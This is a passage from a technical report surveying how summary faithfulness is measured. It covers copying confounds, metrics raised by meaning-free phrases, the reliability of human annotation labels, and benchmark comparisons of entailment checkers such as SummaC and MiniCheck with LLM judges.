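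### Does the trade-off hold for newer language models?

It seems that a summary can score well by copying, though the evidence here is indirect. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that pushes an LLM toward word pairs from the source as it writes. Human evaluators found the resulting summaries more faithful and no less readable, but the summaries paraphrased less. Of the reference words that did not appear in the source, Llama's summaries on CNN/DailyMail contained 4.0% without the method and 2.0% with it.

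Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, studied question answering rather than summarization. They used 839 questions with supporting passages from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words in answers by six LLMs. The models that copied more from the passages hallucinated less. But with only six models, it may be that the better ones happened to copy more as well as hallucinate less.

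They also wrote prompts that make a model copy. One has it answer entirely in sentences from the passage, and another lets it add short transitions between them. On the RAGTruth questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 60 on AlignScore, a trained model that checks one text against another, when the prompt did not demand copying. It scored 93 with the first copying prompt and 73 with the second. But an LLM judge that compared the answers for distortions and false causal claims rated the second copying prompt's answers below the ones written without copying, despite their higher AlignScore.

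*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Prompts that spelled out reasoning steps often made summaries more similar to the references but could make them less faithful. Models with built-in reasoning tended to write summaries that were more faithful but less similar to the references. Letting those models reason more did not reliably improve their summaries and sometimes made them less faithful.

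### Measures that mostly track copying

If copied text is usually faithful, a program can predict faithfulness fairly well by measuring copying, without comparing meanings. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call such a shortcut a spurious correlate. It agrees with human scores on the data at hand but would not on data chosen so that copying and faithfulness differ. In their dialogue example, if half the test responses were professionally written and the rest were ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would appear to measure conversation quality very well.

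On individual summaries in SummEval, which has human ratings of 16 summarizers, the entailment models FactCC and DAE had Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 with the human ratings. Density, a measure of copying, did about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. Both models also correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings, at 0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE.

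Some correlation with density is legitimate, because copying does prevent errors. But a measure that matched the human scores exactly would correlate with density only as much as those scores do, roughly 0.4. Noise in the human scores might explain part of the difference.

They next took every pair of summarizers and checked whether each measure ranked the more faithful one higher. They then repeated this using only the systems that were both abstractive (density below 30) and faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5), so that copying could no longer separate them.

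| Measure | All pairs | Abstractive and faithful systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Copied share | 57% | 27% |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained model | 85% | 59% |

Among the systems that anyone would want to choose between, FactCC and DAE ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. This group contains only some of the 16 systems, so the exact percentages depend on few pairs, but the drop is large for every measure. Unlike FRANK's partial correlations, this test keeps the differences between summarizers and removes most of the variation in copying.

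The last row shows their attempted remedy. They trained an entailment model on FactCC's data and added a second component to predict a summary's density from the model's internal representation. During training, they reversed the signal from this component, so the model learned representations from which density is hard to predict. The correlation between the model's scores and density fell to 0.28. Its 59% is the best result in the group, though not far above chance.

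Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto tested length and perplexity only on dialogue. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Neither feature depends on what the other speaker said, yet on the TopicalChat dataset a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than three trained measures, the best of which had a correlation of 0.32 with those ratings. On PersonaChat the combination came close to the best trained measure, USL-H, which had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length. On DailyDialog perplexity alone matched USL-H, but both agreed poorly with human ratings. At judging whether a Wikipedia passage supported a response, copied share and density both beat the trained measures.

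### Raising a score without correcting anything

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether six newer measures rely on surface features. The measures were QuestEval, the entailment model SummaC-Conv, three models trained to score summaries (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names, new words and relative length. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six measures did worse on the hard summaries, with the sharpest drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. Summaries that people had mislabeled would also tend to fall in the hard group, so labeling errors may explain some of the drop.

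They then edited the summaries. Some edits corrected a factual error, which should raise the score. In others, GPT-4 reworded the summary in a way meant to preserve its meaning, which should not change the score. QuestEval's scores barely changed after the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, for example by changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize".

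Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. Averaging is part of the reason. If Candidate B kept its wrong date but also included "The work will cost £4 million", its hand-counted share of supported facts would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and its FEQA score, averaged over the two sentences, from 0.73 to 0.87.

Averaging can't explain the results of their last experiment, in which they added words with no factual content. They looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses". MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when they added "The document discusses" to the end. The phrase alone scored 0.98. They picked this example for its effect, but on average such additions raised the scores of SummaC-Conv and the three trained models by 0.10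 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarizer such as Llama-7B with a large one such as GPT-4.

The LLM judge hardly responded to these phrases and was the most reliable at rewarding corrections. It was less reliable when the source contradicted well-known facts, scoring an unsupported but true summary above a supported one 3.1% of the time. When the source was accurate, it scored the unsupported summary higher 0.2% of the time.

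Harmless edits also change scores on long documents. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied seven kinds of edit to summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers, and scores shifted for all six measures they tested. Scores from a larger version of MiniCheck shifted least, though negations still affected them, especially in the legal summaries. AlignScore also dropped sharply on legal summaries after paraphrasing.

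### Accounting for copying

The easiest remedy is to report copied share or density next to the faithfulness score. A reader can then see whether an improvement came with more copying, but not how much of the improvement the copying caused. A control curve can estimate that, but it requires several summarizers that differ only in how much they copy. Ladhak and colleagues trained theirs, which works only if the training references vary enough in how much they copy. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) instead rewards or penalizes copied fragments during generation. It also proposes adjusted faithfulness scores that need no control curve and can be calculated for any summarizer.

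Pairing a source-based measure with a coverage measure catches copied text that is faithful but leaves out important content. The bridge story's first sentence gets full marks for faithfulness but only 4/10 on the modified Pyramid score, because it mentions the closure and nothing else in the pyramid. A coverage measure also exposes summaries that avoid errors by saying very little. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a length limit reduced one Llama model's rate of unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6%, and notes that a shorter summary has less room for errors. It therefore also looks at how many of the source's claims the summaries keep.

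Coverage measures do not penalize copying if the copied sentences contain the main news, so copying the opening of a CNN/DailyMail article scores well on ROUGE. This may be acceptable to a reader who only wants an accurate digest, and Long and colleagues see an advantage in copied text being easy to trace to its source. Copying matters more when a researcher claims that a system has become better at paraphrasing.

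For anyone designing a new measure, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto recommend comparing it with simple features such as density, which needs no training.

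## How far can the human labels be trusted?

Researchers test a measure by comparing its scores with human labels, which they treat as correct. But annotators overlook errors, work from different instructions and sometimes disagree about what an error is, so when a measure and a label conflict, the measure may be right.

### Turning annotations into yes or no

Annotators may rate a whole summary, judge it sentence by sentence, name the type of each error, or mark the exact words that are wrong. Benchmarks that combine several collections then reduce all of this to one yes or no per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, list the rules for many collections, including these four:

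| What annotators do | Collection | When the summary counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the whole summary from 1 to 5 | SummEval | All three experts gave it 5 |
| Accept or reject each sentence | QAGS | A majority accepted every sentence |
| Accept or reject each sentence, and name the error | FRANK | Most annotators found no error |
| Mark the false words | CLIFF | It has no marked words |

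A SummEval summary with expert scores of 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one with three 1s. The label can also depend on whether votes are combined first across annotators or across sentences. Suppose three annotators each reject a different sentence of a three-sentence summary. The summary is faithful under the QAGS rule, because two of the three annotators accept each sentence, but unfaithful under the FRANK rule, because all three found an error.

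Even the length of the rating scale has some effect on how systems rank. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared 5-point and 10-point scales for four summarizers. On both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the best and worst systems stayed the same, but the middle two, which were close together, swapped places.

The FEQA data records the share of workers who called a sentence faithful, rather than a yes-or-no label. Durmus and colleagues first asked workers whether the sentence made sense, then whether it was faithful, and finally whether any unfaithful information was missing from the source or contradicted it.

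### What the agreement figures mean

In FRANK, an average of 91% of annotators gave the majority answer about a sentence. In the FEQA data, the average was about 77%, or 74% without BertSum's CNN/DailyMail sentences, which nearly everyone accepted. These percentages look high partly because a majority is always more than half. If annotators chose randomly between two answers, the average would be 75% with FRANK's three workers and 69% with FEQA's five. The FEQA data also has no copied sentences, which are the easiest to judge.

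Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for FRANK's crowd workers. Their figures imply that two workers agreed on about 82% of sentences, compared with about 57% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.58. Agreement on the type of error was lower, at 0.39, even for sentences that all three workers had rejected.

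The workers' majority vote agreed much better with an expert (kappa 0.86). It can exceed the 0.58 because a vote cancels out many individual mistakes. In an earlier study that Pagnoni and colleagues cite, the figure was 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 with more than nine. The 0.86 comes from one expert and 201 sentences. The paper gives the sample as 20 summaries, but FRANK's summaries average about two sentences, so the sample was probably every system's summary of 20 articles.

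Voting can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. When two of FRANK's workers marked a wrong or missing referent and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues think that people who have just read the article fill in the missing name without noticing. Workers kept doing this even though the instructions warned them about it.

SummEval shows that people can agree with each other and still be wrong. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate each summary for four qualities. The crowd workers agreed with each other more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41), but the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. One accurate but repetitive summary got 5.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.2 from the crowd, while a summary with factual errors got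 2.0 from the experts and 3.4 from the crowd. The crowd workers seem to have based all four ratings on their overall impression of a summary.

The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, and could see each other's ratings. Their alpha rose to 0.71. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 for consistency alone and 0.40 for relevance. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) gives 0.8 as the usual threshold for strong agreement, so the consistency ratings just about reach it. But some of that agreement may come from experts moving toward each other's scores.

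### Does one false sentence make a summary unfaithful?

By the usual definition it does. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators are more lenient and accept a summary if most of its sentences are true. Take this summary of the bridge story:

> The council will close the Mill Road bridge. Engineers found cracks. The work will last until March.

If a supported sentence counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, the three sentences score 1, 1 and 0. There are two ways to combine them:

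- **Minimum:** take the lowest score, which is 0. This is the strict definition.
- **Mean:** take the average, which is 0.67. This gives credit for the true sentences.

The benchmarks label whole summaries, not individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five open LLMs judge each sentence. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum of the LLMs' sentence scores than with the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds as long as the LLMs' error rate is below a threshold that depends on the benchmark.

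The evaluation used four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 CNN/DailyMail summaries from SummEval, FRANK and two other collections. AggreFact-Other has 644 texts, most of them answers to questions. DiverSumm has 563 summaries, many of them of long documents such as government reports and scientific papers. HaluEval has 20,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries, half of them references and half written by ChatGPT to contain errors. For each benchmark, the table gives the Pearson correlation with the labels, first for the minimum and then for the mean.

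| LLM judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

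The mean did better for all five LLMs on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. The evidence is mixed on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, where the mean did better for three of the five, often by very little. But a near-tie doesn't prove that annotators were strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from lenient annotators.

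The two benchmarks with uniform results are the least informative about human annotators. Nobody annotated HaluEval's summaries, because its designers counted every reference as faithful. In AggreFact-Other, the person who checked a sample couldn't classify 54% of its sentences, often because software had cut the text into fragments. For two of the LLMs, AggreFact-Other's labels correlated better with the highest sentence score than with the mean, and it is hard to imagine an annotator accepting a summary because one sentence in it is true.

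Mistakes by the LLMs could also explain some of the results. A judge that is wrong about one sentence in eight will pass every sentence of a faithful three-sentence summary only 67% of the time, so its errors hurt the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues estimated each LLM's error rate from 25 summaries per benchmark, and every estimate was below the threshold. They write that the confidence intervals were below it too, but their table contradicts this. On AggreFact-CNN, the threshold is 0.175 and the intervals have upper limits between 0.22 and 0.26. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five intervals cross the threshold.

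A manual audit gives more direct evidence. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries that were labeled faithful but contained a sentence that all five LLMs had flagged as unfaithful. They then checked those sentences.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five LLMs flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
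| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One SummEval summary says Barcelona are six points clear, but the article says the manager is six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors are less serious, such as a leftover "CLICK HERE" line from a news website. On AggreFact-CNN, the benchmark closest to the studies in this report, only 2% of the faithful labels looked suspicious. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because an error had to be plain enough for all five LLMs to catch it.

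The audit can't show why an annotator accepted a false sentence. Some may have missed the error and others may have noticed and forgiven it, but the label is equally wrong for anyone who uses it.

People can still miss errors when they judge single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences into roughly five small claims each. For every LLM, the mean of the claim scores again correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did. When they checked 20 sentences that people had accepted but all five LLMs had flagged, nine contained a real error. One said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source only recorded that "the ayes have it".

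When annotators are lenient, lenient measures look more accurate than they should. Suppose annotators accept the bridge summary above despite its false last sentence. An averaging measure would give it about 0.67, and a strict one would give it 0. The averaging measure would look more accurate because its score is closer to the label, even though the strict score is correct.

FEQA averages over its questions, so lenient human labels could favor it over a stricter version that used only the worst answer. FRANK's human score explicitly favors averaging, because it is the share of sentences without an error. Zhang and colleagues did not test FEQA, so the size of the effect on its published correlations is unknown. FEQA's own data consists of single sentences, so its annotators could only have been lenient about details within a sentence.

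### Checking the labels again

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in SummEval and in QAGS-C, the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each summary contained a hallucination. At least one model's answer differed from the label for 41 of the 235 QAGS-C summaries and 242 of the 1,600 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 from SummEval.

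When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). Including cases where only one model disagreed, the adjudicators overturned 22 of the 41 disputed QAGS-C labels and 78 of the 100 disputed SummEval labels. In 56 of those 78, they found a hallucination in a summary that all three experts had rated 5 out of 5.

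The adjudicators were not independent of the models. They saw the original label, each model's reason and the words it had marked as false. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, they settled it by a majority vote in which the models had two of the five votes. The adjudicators also had no shared definition of hallucination.

The models' explanations may have influenced the adjudicators. When both models flagged a hallucination in a summary labeled faithful, the adjudicators agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases. When both flagged no errors in a summary labeled unfaithful, the adjudicators agreed in only 27 of 40. An explanation that points to a specific error may be more convincing, even if the error isn't real. But a real error is also easier to confirm when someone has shown you where to look, so many of these corrections are probably right.

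The adjudicators also never looked at summaries where both models agreed with the label, so any wrong labels among them remain. The corrected labels are therefore a biased test of these two models. On QAGS-C, Gemini's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% after the corrections, which were based partly on its own objections.

### Where careful readers differ

Annotators would still disagree on some labels even if nobody made a mistake. Most people would accept the inference about June in the bridge reference, but a strict reader could object that the council might reopen the bridge before the work ends.

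Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give such cases their own labels. A summary sentence is "out-dependent" if the source alone does not entail it, but the source and world knowledge together do. In their example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus got a green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters six times. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't say so.

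A sentence is "ambiguous" if it has two readings that should get different labels. In one summary, a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from LLM-written summaries. About 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were out-dependent (judging them requires outside knowledge), and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. For GPT-5, only 6% were unfaithful, but 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on how a benchmark treats those sentences. As summarizers make fewer plain errors, rules about outside knowledge have more effect on the measured error rate.

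Annotators may not notice that they are using outside knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, a summary gave the year of a Booker Prize shortlist as 2014. All the annotators accepted the date, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. The FEQA guidelines told workers to avoid using general knowledge, but this is hard to do.

Disagreement doesn't always mean a case is uncertain, either. Another FaithBench summary said a golfer tied a record by hitting two holes-in-one. Two of the four annotators thought whether this was a hallucination depended on whom you ask. But in the source, the record was clearly for five holes-in-one that day by all the players combined, so the summary is wrong.

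It also matters whether a label is meant to measure faithfulness or factuality. In question answering, Valjakka and colleagues found that one automatic labeling method marked 52.9% of correct answers as hallucinations. When they removed the extra details from the answers, the figure fell to 23.2%. The method tested whether the reference answer supported every detail, but the researchers wanted to know whether the answers were true.

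### What a better protocol contains

Ding and colleagues' own procedure avoids several of these problems. Their annotators first had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. For each sentence, they answered smaller questions, such as whether it stated a fact and whether the source supported it, and the software rejected any final label that conflicted with those answers. They had to give evidence from the source to label a sentence unfaithful, and link to a reliable web page to label it out-dependent. A second annotator reviewed every label. Five LLMs then checked the labels outside the two uncertain categories, and the annotators rechecked any label that at least one LLM disagreed with.

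To check that FRANK's annotators were paying attention, Pagnoni and colleagues inserted sentences with deliberate errors, such as a swapped pronoun or a sentence from another article, and blocked workers who caught fewer than half of them. They switched to judging single sentences after whole-summary ratings produced lower agreement in a pilot study.

Annotators should give their first answers alone, and researchers should report agreement both before and after any discussion. If LLMs help to find wrong labels, reviewers should judge each label before they see the models' reasons. They should also review a random sample of the cases where the models agree with the label, to estimate how many wrong labels the models missed.

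To prevent averaging, annotators can judge each claim separately, and a fixed rule can then determine the verdict on the whole summary. If researchers also publish the individual judgements, others can apply a stricter or more lenient rule to the same data.

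## Do entailment models and LLM judges check faithfulness better?

A program can check a summary claim by claim, as a careful annotator does. FEQA does this indirectly, through questions, whereas an entailment model or an LLM judge can compare each claim with the source. Entailment models and LLM judges have both beaten FEQA-style measures in most comparisons since 2021, although the best question-based measures sometimes matched them.

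### A grid of sentences

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did poorly. One model distinguished faithful summaries from unfaithful ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed the size of the input. Most entailment datasets pair one sentence with another, so they give a model little training in comparing a summary with a whole article.

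Their solution is to split both texts into sentences and run the entailment model on every pair. Their example has four source sentences and three summary sentences, which gives a 4 × 3 table. Each cell is the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
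| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of the method, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest value in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them to get 0.67. The low third value shows where the error is. When the same model compared the two texts as wholes, it gave a probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

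A single maximum can be a fluke, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score.

Splitting the texts into sentences helped some entailment models much more than others. With a model trained on a standard dataset, SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 56% on whole texts and 70% on pairs of sentences. With a model also trained on VitaminC, it scored 72% either way, so better training data helped about as much as smaller inputs. VitaminC pairs claims with the text of Wikipedia pages before and after a factual revision, so a small change in the evidence can reverse the right answer.

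On the six collections of labeled summaries in the SummaC benchmark, the entailment model SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for QuestEval and 58.7% for FEQA, which are both question-based measures. SummaC-Conv also processed 433 documents per minute, compared with 34 for FEQA. QAFactEval, another question-based measure, soon scored higher than SummaC-Conv on the same benchmark.

### Facts spread over several sentences

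The grid fails on the bridge story. Candidate A ("Experts spotted damage, so a crossing on Mill Road is being shut till June") combines facts from all three source sentences. No single source sentence entails it, so even a perfect entailment model would give it a score near 0. Candidate B and the true reference would get the same score. Only Candidate C, which repeats part of one source sentence, would pass. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem with sentences that combine several facts.

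Splitting the candidates into shorter claims helps, but not enough. The source's second sentence supports A's claim about the damage, and its first supports the claim about the closure. No single sentence supports the June date, which depends on both the first sentence, which says the bridge will close for repairs, and the third, which says when the work ends. A would therefore score 2/3, the same as B with its false date. Laban and colleagues also tried blocks of two sentences, but these would put the first and third sentences in different blocks.

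Later checkers compare each claim with more text at once. AlignScore uses larger chunks of the source, and its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from several tasks that involve comparing texts. *MiniCheck* (2024) instead describes a small set of examples designed to teach a model to combine sentences:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together.
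3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all of these sentences, which supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out, so that it no longer supports the claim.

If the fact is that the bridge will be shut until June, the two sentences could be "The bridge will close for repairs" and "The repairs will last until June". The fact does not follow from either sentence alone. A second set of examples was made by deleting sentences from real documents. Together the two sets contain only 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model was trained on these and 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset.

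If such a model worked perfectly, it would accept Candidate A and reject Candidate B. It would not show which part of B was wrong, because it returns a single score for the sentence.

### What an LLM judge does

An LLM can do the whole check in one step, but a common procedure has four:

1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Find the words in the source that bear on each claim.
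3. Decide whether they support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The table shows the results of applying this by hand to the two candidates. It covers the three facts counted earlier and one more claim, the link between the cracks and the closure.

| Candidate | Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts spotted damage. | "Engineers found cracks" | Supported |
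| A | A crossing on Mill Road is being shut. | "to close the Mill Road bridge" | Supported |
| A | It is being shut till June. | "for repairs"; "last until June" | Supported |
| A | The damage is the reason. | "found cracks"; "for repairs" | Supported |
| B | The council will close the Mill Road bridge. | "voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge" | Supported |
| B | It will be closed until March. | "last until June" | Contradicted |
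| B | Engineers found cracks. | "Engineers found cracks" | Supported |
| B | The closure follows the discovery. | "found cracks"; "for repairs" | Supported |

A scores 4/4 and B scores 3/4, or B scores 0 if one false claim makes a summary unfaithful. Either way, the judge correctly ranks A above B, while ROUGE, BERTScore and FEQA all get the order wrong. The judge accepts "experts" for "engineers" because it compares meanings, and it can check "so" and "after", which FEQA's questions don't cover. The quoted evidence also lets a person verify each decision quickly.

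Splitting a sentence into separate facts can expose an error that is easy to overlook. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". One of the sentence's four facts is unsupported, because the expert in the source accepts that airlines can't control the weather and objects only to the excuse about labor.

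On average, though, splitting does little for accuracy, so the main reason to split a summary is to find out which claim is wrong. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Every extra claim is another chance to reject a true sentence by mistake. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found that splitting helped weaker checkers more. It raised AlignScore's average from 58% to 65% but lowered that of a larger MiniCheck model from 73.5% to 71%.

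### Entailment against the older measures

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 measures on 11 collections of labeled texts, five of them summaries. The results are ROC AUC scores, the chance that a measure scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gets 50%. ROUGE and BERTScore precision both compare each text with its source here. Q², a question-based measure, uses an entailment model to compare the answers.

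| Measure | FRANK | SummEval | XSum, Maynez and colleagues' labels | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, whole texts | 89 | 81 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| SummaC-ZS | 89 | 82 | 71 | 81 | 78 | 80 |
| Q² | 88 | 79 | 69 | 84 | 71 | 78 |
| BERTScore precision | 84 | 77 | 63 | 69 | 50 | 69 |
| QuestEval | 84 | 70 | 65 | 64 | 56 | 68 |
| ROUGE-L | 80 | 69 | 48 | 67 | 53 | 63 |

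Entailment has the highest average score, with Q² close behind. The whole-text model used 11 billion parameters, and a smaller version scored almost five points lower across the wider set of tasks. Averaging the scores of the top three measures beat each one alone on most collections, so they do not all make the same mistakes.

Every measure looks good on FRANK, probably because FRANK pools summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. ROUGE-L scores 80% on FRANK but is close to chance on the two collections that contain only XSum summaries. Pooling may also explain why FEQA got its best SummaC benchmark result, 70%, on FRANK, even though its partial correlation there was poor.

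### Rankings change with the age of the summaries

Most of the labeled summaries in these collections came from systems that were already out of date. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) merged nine collections into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the kind of system that wrote them. The oldest group includes PtGen and BottomUp. The middle group contains early systems based on the Transformer, the design behind BERT and today's LLMs. The newest group contains BART, Pegasus and T5, which are also old by now.

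The table gives balanced accuracy on the CNN/DailyMail summaries. For the first three columns of results, Tang and colleagues chose a separate cutoff between "faithful" and "unfaithful" for each collection. For the last column, they used one cutoff for all the newest summaries.

| Measure | Oldest | Middle | Newest | Newest, one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 67.8% |
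| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 61.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 70.2% |

QAFactEval ranks first on summaries from the oldest systems but fourth of five on those from the newest. Older systems made obvious mistakes, such as repetition, that some measures had become good at detecting. The oldest systems produced about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so an overall average mainly reflected errors that newer systems no longer made.

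The last column shows how uncertain the new ranking is. Changing only the cutoff moves SummaC-Conv from first to last and QuestEval from second to first. The margins of error are about four points, and QuestEval's lead over the other trained measures is not statistically significant. There was no such decline on XSum, where QAFactEval did slightly better on the newest summaries (66%) than on the oldest (60.5%).

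### LLMs as checkers

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people labeled individual sentences, most of them written by recent models. Four of the datasets contain summaries, and the rest contain mainly answers to questions. Every checker used the midpoint of its scale as the cutoff, as it would have to on new data without labels. The cost covers checking all 13,000 test sentences.

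| Checker | Average of ten | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 76.5% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 69.9% | 74.3% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 52.4% | 71.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 51.1% | 61.5% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 54.3% | 62.1% | $1.87 |

The three older checkers did little better than guessing on CNN/DailyMail, probably partly because the cutoff was fixed. Tang and colleagues found that CNN/DailyMail needs a higher cutoff than XSum because its summaries stay close to the source and even unfaithful ones score high.

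MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers also assembled the benchmark, but it did well in Tamber and colleagues' separate comparison too. When LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, later opened, a 7-billion-parameter version, Bespoke-MiniCheck, ranked first, ahead of general-purpose models such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a specialized checker would compare with an LLM from late 2026.

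### Hard cases and FaithBench

FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark by Bao and colleagues, contains ten LLMs' summaries of 75 articles, labeled by human annotators. Bao and colleagues chose the articles whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about most. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench and on three collections chosen in other ways, namely the newest summaries in AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth, and the meeting summaries in TofuEval. HHEM is the detector that Vectara builds for its hallucination leaderboard. The figures are balanced accuracies for judging whole summaries, and both LLMs used the same prompt.

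| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

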